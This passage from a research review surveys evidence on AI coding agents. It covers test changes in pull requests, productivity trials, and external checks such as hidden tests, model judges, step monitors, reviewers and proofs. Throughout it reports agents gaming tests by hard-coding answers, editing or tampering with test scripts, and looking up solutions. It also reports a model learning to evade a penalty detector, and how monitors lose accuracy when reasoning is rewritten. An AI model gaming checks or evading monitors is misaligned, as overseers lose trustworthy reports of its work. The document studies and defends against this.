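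### Whether agents change the tests

The experiments on test gaming leave open whether agents weaken tests in real projects. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that agents had worked on with 95,759 human ones, all from 391 Java projects. Overall, 60.1% of the agent pull requests and 59.4% of the human ones changed test code. Within the same project, and for changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times as high when an agent took part. In a project where people change tests in 60% of pull requests, agents would change them in about 71%. The overall percentages hide this difference, which can happen when agents do more of their work in projects that test less.

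Agents mostly added tests. They were less likely than people to modify existing tests (odds ratios of 0.70 to 0.76) or delete them (0.51 to 0.77). This is mildly reassuring, because regularly deleting or rewriting failing tests would raise those ratios. But the study covers only merged work, so reviewers may have rejected the worst cases, and the counts don't measure whether a modified test became weaker. Leaving a test unchanged can also be a mistake. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three agents did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour.

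Many changes also get little testing. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) reports that agents changed tests in only 49.6% of the pull requests that changed code. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines, so passing them was no evidence that the new code worked.

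Agents' own tests can also be weak because they use mocks, which are stand-ins for part of the program or an outside service. A test that uses a mock can pass even if the real thing would fail, as with the plugin that worked with a stand-in but hung in the real program. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' test commits (saved sets of changes) added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits.

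### Before and after a project adopts an agent

Pull requests show what happened to individual changes, but not whether a project would have done better without an agent. Researchers estimate this with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a project adds 1,000 lines a month before adopting an agent and 1,500 afterwards, while similar projects without one go from 1,000 to 1,200. Researchers would attribute 300 of the 500 extra lines to the agent, because the project would probably have added the other 200 anyway. This assumes that, without the agent, the project would have followed the same trend as the others.

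He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, applied this method to 806 open-source projects that had adopted the AI code editor Cursor by March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects for comparison. They dated each project's adoption from the first Cursor settings file in its repository. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used nearly the same method to study agents that submit their own pull requests. It separated 401 projects with no earlier sign of an AI code editor from 117 that had already used one.

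Both studies measured cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, and static-analysis warnings, which come from software that looks for likely problems without running the code. The table shows the average changes after adoption. An asterisk marks those that could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome | Cursor | Agents as the first AI tool | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
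| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Code complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

In the first month with Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, but this gain was gone after two months. The extra warnings and complexity remained throughout the six months the researchers followed. In projects whose first AI tool was an agent, the higher output lasted too, with roughly 50% to 110% more lines added in the months after the initial spike. Output rose only briefly in projects that had used an AI editor before the agent, and it was below the expected level by the sixth month.

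Much of the increase in warnings and complexity may only reflect larger programs. When He and colleagues adjusted for the amount of code, Cursor's effect on warnings disappeared and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%. More complexity did predict slower work later, but they estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel Cursor's boost, so it can't explain why the gain vanished within two months. They think many developers tried Cursor and gave up on it.

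In the study of autonomous agents, projects that already used an AI editor had significantly higher complexity than expected two months before their first agent pull request. The agent can't have caused that, so some of the later increase in complexity may also have other causes.

Projects that give agents written instructions seem to do better. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalysed the same data to compare repositories with and without files such as coding rules for AI tools. Among projects where agents were the first AI tool, complexity rose by 27% with such files and 53% without them. The instructions may have helped, but teams that write them are probably also more careful in other ways. The researchers call the result "hypothesis-generating".

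### METR's trials with developers

METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, so its results don't depend on who chooses to use AI (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, which usually meant Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

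Tasks in the trial took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The trial is good evidence about those tools on familiar, mature projects, but the tools are now far out of date.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part before, though the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

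METR considers the new results unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

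Randomisation can't correct for tasks that never enter the experiment. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI would then save 20% of the total time. The experiment would measure a saving of only 12.5% if the developer withheld two of those four tasks, and no saving if they withheld all four.

METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest that newer models "cause material acceleration". Both intervals include no effect, so the more cautious wording fits better.

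In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how AI affected their work. The median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. The first trial is a good reason to doubt these estimates, since the developers who took part believed they had sped up when they had slowed down. METR's own staff, who know about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

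These experiments measure time, but a faster developer may merge code with more mistakes. Some participants in the second trial said that the quality of their work, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI.

### What companies report

Companies often report how much of their code AI writes. Xia and Miller cite claims that AI writes close to 30% of Microsoft's code and 75% of new code at Google, and that Meta aims for AI to do half of all development by late 2026. In a survey of more than 200 technology decision-makers, 67% said that agents wrote over half of their organisation's weekly code.

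These figures describe volume only. To judge reliability, readers would also need companies to report how many changes caused a fault or had to be rolled back, and how many of those an agent wrote. Both the failure rate and the total number of failures matter. If a team makes 1,000 changes a month and 5% fail, it has 50 failures. If agents help it make 2,000 and 4% fail, each change is less likely to fail, but the team has 80 failures.

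The closest evidence is indirect. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), a 2024 survey of tens of thousands of developers by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, found that organisations' delivery speed and stability were declining even as developers expected AI to make them more productive. But the survey came before most companies used agents, and the decline could have had many other causes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had access to 441 private repositories from 27 companies, but used them only to study AI instruction files. Their results on quality come from open-source projects.

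### Old models and different measurements

Much of the field evidence is about agents from 2025. The projects studied by He and colleagues had adopted Cursor by March 2025, and METR's first trial ended in June. The AIDev data on merge rates, reverts and follow-up fixes end by August, less than three months after Codex came out. The studies by Milanese and colleagues and by Xia and Miller run into spring 2026, but still end before the current models appeared. Newer models' changes could be merged more often and need fewer repairs. METR's trials are the only direct comparison over time with some of the same people, and they suggest improvement: developers were 19% slower with AI in the first trial and 18% faster in the later one.

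Some of the conflicting studies cover the same agents in the same months, so older models can't explain every disagreement. Codex had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's study but the highest rate of follow-up fixes, 5.5% within 30 days, in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. Developers can fix a change without reverting it, and the two studies compared different sets of projects.

Both measures also count only mistakes that somebody noticed. Fewer than 5% of agents' merged pull requests received follow-up fixes, yet Qi and colleagues found changed behaviour in nearly half of the merged performance fixes they ran. Performance fixes are unusually easy to get wrong, and some of those changes may have been harmless. The researchers found them by running the code on inputs that the projects' tests had left out, and merge records and counts of later fixes cannot replace that kind of testing.

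## Checks made by something other than the agent

A user who can't study every patch can add a check that the agent doesn't control. Hidden tests run the finished code on inputs the agent never saw, and a monitor reads the agent's commands as well as its code. A second model can review the patch, and a proof checker can confirm that the code meets a precise specification.

### The arithmetic of a second check

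Suppose 100 patches have passed a project's tests and 20 of them are wrong, close to the rate SWE-ABS found. If a second check catches 70% of the wrong patches and rejects 10% of the correct ones, it accepts 6 wrong patches and 72 correct ones. Of those 78 patches, 7.7% are wrong.

In general, if w is the share of wrong patches, c the share of those that the check catches and f the share of correct patches it rejects, the share of accepted patches that are wrong is

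w(1 − c) / (w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − f)).

The improvement from 20% to about 8% costs eight correct patches, which make up more than a third of the 22 rejections.

This calculation assumes that the check catches 70% of the wrong patches that passed the tests. That rate may be very different from its catch rate on wrong patches in general. Suppose the agent wrote 50 wrong patches and the tests stopped 30 of them. A check that catches 70% of all wrong patches would catch 35 of the 50. If the mistakes it misses are unrelated to the ones the tests miss, it catches 14 of the remaining 20, as before. But if it tends to catch the same mistakes as the tests, 30 of its 35 catches could be patches the tests had already stopped, leaving only five catches among the other 20. Then 15 of the 87 accepted patches are wrong, or 17%, so the second check has added very little.

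### Hidden tests and a model as judge

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting test gaming on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. For each problem, the agent had a folder containing the problem, a solution file to complete, some test cases and a script to run them. It had ten minutes and could edit everything in the folder. Nine of the problems had tests that contradicted the problem or accepted only one of several correct answers.

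The three detectors worked as follows:

- **Held-out tests.** The researchers withheld 30% of each problem's test cases, up to a maximum of ten. A solution that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one was suspicious.
- **Edit detection.** Software flagged any change to the test files, including deletion.
- **A model as judge.** A language model read the problem and the final solution, and classified the solution as gaming, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. It didn't see the test cases.

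The researchers then read 27 suspicious solutions themselves. Outright gaming was rare on the 145 ordinary problems. Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded test answers once, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did so three times, and Gemini CLI edited the test script once. Claude Code also submitted heuristics for 20.7% of these problems. One heuristic searched for the answer when the input was small and printed 0 when it was large. Each agent hard-coded answers to between two and four of the nine faulty problems.

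The judge agreed closely with the human reviewers, who had identified 12 cases of gaming among 308 solutions from Codex and Claude Code. When GPT-5 was the judge, it wrongly flagged one solution on the ordinary problems and missed no cases. On the faulty problems, it wrongly flagged two solutions and missed two cases. In both missed cases, the agent had written code to match a wrong test case. The judge couldn't see the test, so the code looked like an honest mistake.

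The held-out tests did worse. Fourteen solutions passed every visible test and failed a held-out one, but four of these were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case, and GPT-5 correctly classified those four as legitimate. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed all the held-out tests too. Edit detection flagged six runs, all by Gemini CLI, and none was a false pass. In five, the agent deleted the test files after solving the problem, apparently to tidy up, and in the sixth its solution was correct anyway.

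These results may somewhat overstate the judge's accuracy. The researchers checked only a sample of the solutions that no detector had flagged, so they would have missed most cases that escaped all three detectors. Short contest problems are also easy to judge, and Zhong and colleagues found that model judges did much worse on SWE-bench tasks.

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's tests of GPT-5, in which the model cheated in 18 of 789 runs. METR's judge missed 16.7% of the cheating runs and flagged 4.6% of the honest ones. That works out to 15 correct flags and about 35 false ones, so a reviewer would have to read all 50 or so flagged runs to find the 15 that involved cheating.

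### Why hidden tests worked better in SpecBench

Hidden tests revealed large failures in SpecBench but added little in EvilGenie. The results are compatible because the hidden tests differ. EvilGenie draws its hidden tests at random from the same pool as the visible ones, so they mostly check the same things with other inputs. SpecBench uses hidden tests that combine features the visible tests check one at a time.

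In the date parser example, Patch B misreads dates only in the first twelve days of a month, so it would pass a hidden test for 25/12/2026 as well as the visible one for 14/3/2026. Only a test with a date like 05/04/2026 would reveal the mistake.

The two studies also use hidden tests for different purposes. EvilGenie uses them to detect gaming, so it counts as a false alarm when an honest but slow program fails one. A user who needs the program to work would still want to know about that failure. Hidden tests also take few resources to run, and comments claiming that the code is correct can't affect their results.

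### Judging a whole program

Judging an agent's work is harder when the agent has written an entire program. *The Verification Horizon*, from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes an evaluator agent that draws up a checklist from the specification and tests the program against it. Early versions of the evaluator often read the code without running it. They also repaired faults before scoring the program, ran the program's own tests instead of writing new ones, or explained away failures.

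The team measured how often the evaluator picked the best of up to four programs, as ranked by the original project's tests. Instructions against these habits, and against reading more code than necessary, helped raise that rate from 57.9% to 67.4%. Adding more rules lowered it to 59.6%. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the evaluator, it was 70.4%.

### Monitoring the agent's steps

A finished patch doesn't show whether the agent worked out the fix or copied it. The Qwen Team therefore also examined the steps that one of its models took on training tasks:

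| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Shaping the patch to suit the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the software that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Altering tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
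| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Only the two kinds of lookup were associated with a higher pass rate. The other behaviours may still have helped, since an agent is more likely to try them on tasks it is failing. The team had removed later versions from the repositories' history, so searching that history brought little benefit.

The team then added a monitor to the training process:

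1. Record the agent's commands, network connections and git operations, the files it opens or edits, and its final patch.
2. Compare the record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the merged pull request.
3. Reduce the reward when a pattern matches.
4. From time to time, have another agent read a sample of runs and add any new tricks to the list.

These are the results of training with and without the monitor, averaged over three SWE-bench benchmarks:

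| Share of runs | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no suspicious step | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a suspicious step | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The ordinary score fell by nearly eight points, so anyone looking only at that score would have thought the monitor made the model worse. The 20-point rise in clean passes probably overstates the gain in skill, because every pass that used a looked-up answer counted as a failure, and Cursor's audit showed that agents can often solve such tasks without looking up the answer.

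The same monitor produced the counts, so a run that used a trick missing from its list would be counted as clean. The regular updates reduce this problem but can't eliminate it. Such a monitor also can't detect an honest misreading of the request, because the agent's steps look normal.

Monitoring works much better when the monitor can read the agent's reasoning. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.4 as a monitor on records of agents exploiting flawed tasks and set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the exploits when it saw the full record, 62% when the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove any mention of cheating, and 44% when it saw only commands and their output.

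*HackTrace* (2026) looks for shortcuts in the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it generates code, rather than in the text it writes. When researchers used a detector based on telltale words as a training penalty, the model learned to evade it. A penalty based on activations kept working as the model changed, but nobody has yet tested it against a model that is trying to defeat it.

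### A second model as reviewer

Many teams now have a second model review each patch before merging it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested this on 90 Django patches that agents had submitted for SWE-bench Verified. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to the stronger SWE-ABS tests and a check of the labels. The reviewer saw the issue, the repository and the patch, and could write and run its own tests.

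| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Each model also reviewed the patches at medium effort. Over all nine settings, the reviewers rejected 205 of 495 wrong submissions (41%) and 27 of 315 correct ones (9%). At those rates, a review would reduce the share of wrong patches in the earlier example from 20% to about 14%. These rates suit the calculation because every patch had already passed the first check. Reviews cost little, averaging nine cents each for Opus and half a cent for Haiku.

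The reviewers may be better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks, so accepting them could be reasonable. If those 32 are excluded, the experiment no longer shows that more effort helps. Shen works for Trust My Bot, which makes software that runs such a review before every push, so the company had little to gain from a poor result.

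More elaborate instructions don't necessarily make a reviewer more accurate. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that asking a model to explain its decision and propose fixes can make it find faults in correct code. In the first example, a reviewer that rejected 30% of correct patches instead of 10% would discard 24 good patches instead of eight, and 9.7% of the patches it accepted would still be wrong.

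### Reviewers that share the author's blind spots

Two reviewers that each miss 30% of mistakes would together miss 9% if their misses were independent, but 30% if they missed the same mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family are closer to the second case because they share training data and design. It adds that a reviewer without a specification can only check the code against itself.

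Models from different developers can also share mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

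Song's own experiment used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of them code, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The same-model reviews are also hard to check because their records lack the models' original output.

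A reviewer can also repeat the tests' mistakes. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, asked models to accept or reject code, some of which tampered with the test program to fake a pass. The reviewers blocked most of the fakes, but most reviewers accepted more fakes when the researchers told them that the code had passed. Withholding the test result therefore seems an easy way to keep the review independent of the tests. Reviewers that accepted almost no fakes also rejected some genuine solutions.

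Hu and colleagues also had agents review and revise their own code. This reduced test gaming by every model, but most still did it sometimes.

### Teams of agents

Dividing a project among several agents doesn't guarantee that any of them checks the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, catching at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, because treating 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients would already bring the average to $1,445.

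Teams of agents gave up more sepsis detection for the sake of the budget than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five or less for two other models. In a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

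The researchers had a model read the agents' transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams using Mythos Preview were less likely to run the complete program on real data, less likely to notice that the program missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Across the five models, these three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They accounted for much less of the gap on the recommender task.

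Reviews didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to edit any file. This brought the teams close to the single agent's results in nearly every case.

The study covers only Claude models and measures how agents balance conflicting goals rather than how they find bugs. But the teams' failure resembles that of the database in SpecBench, whose features worked separately but failed when combined. Someone has to test the assembled program and have the authority to change it.

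Agents that share code can also spread test gaming. Hu and colleagues trained small open models that learned to fake passes, then showed the models' code to other agents as examples from a teammate. After seeing ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 84.9% of its submissions on new tasks, compared with 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

They also worked out when such a trick spreads through a chain of agents. Suppose each agent sees k passing submissions from the agent before it. Let θ be the chance that it copies the trick when one of them contains it, and u the chance that it solves the task honestly when none does. While the trick is rare, each step multiplies its share of passing submissions by about

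R = kθ / u.

If k is 5 and θ is 5%, R is 0.5 when agents solve half the tasks honestly, and the trick dies out. When they solve only a fifth honestly, R is 1.25 and the trick spreads. Hard tasks are the most vulnerable because they have fewer honest solutions to dilute the fakes.

### Proofs that software can check

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, whereas tests cover only the inputs somebody chose. A programmer first writes a formal specification, which states in a logical language what must be true of the program. The agent then writes the code and a proof that the code meets the specification. A proof checker such as Lean or Dafny verifies the proof, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it. If the checker accepts the proof, the code meets the specification on every input, assuming that the checker and the software that runs the code are sound.

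Agents are already good at verifying small programs. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) verified 725 of the 782 programs in DafnyBench (92.7%). Whole repositories are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) converted 43 real projects to Lean and gave agents 90 minutes per project to write the functions and prove that they met the project's specifications. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting completed 27 projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight and Claude Sonnet 5 completed two. Opus and Sonnet were often still writing proofs when time ran out.

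GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 63% of the projects. Ye and colleagues give no credit for an unfinished project because any unproved specification could leave a bug undetected. The specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to prove often depended on facts about several parts of the program at once.

Agents can also try to game a proof checker, for instance by adding an assumption that makes the proof trivial. Vero's grader accepts only approved assumptions and screens for other tricks. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to prove, the grader rejected 14% for such cheating.

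### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker compares the code with the specification, not with what the user wanted. One of Vero's examples requires a newly created bank account to have a balance of zero. On its own, this requirement would allow the function to erase every other account. In the date parser example, an agent that misread the request could specify that the first number is the month and then prove that its code turns 05/04/2026 into 4 May.

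*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is at least zero, a function that always returns zero meets it. A proper specification would require the result to be in the list and at least as large as every number in it.

They also found that an accepted proof may establish very little. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method for writing verified programs, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results on a set of short problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs did not state what the result should be. For those programs, Dafny had confirmed basic properties, such as that the program finishes, but not that it gives the right answer.

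Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every program to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Some of those tests may be faulty, but most of the failures probably come from specifications that didn't capture the request. Ordinary tests are still useful for verified code because they can reveal mistakes in the specification.

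People get specifications wrong too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short problems with human-written specifications in Lean. They found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. On the problems with sound specifications, the best agent wrote code and proved that it met the specification up to 96.2% of the time.

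Agents can help find some of these errors. Vero lets them submit a proof that no program could meet a specification or that two specifications contradict each other, and Ye and colleagues used such proofs to correct the benchmark. A consistent specification that describes the wrong behavior would pass this check, so someone who knows what the software is for still has to read it.
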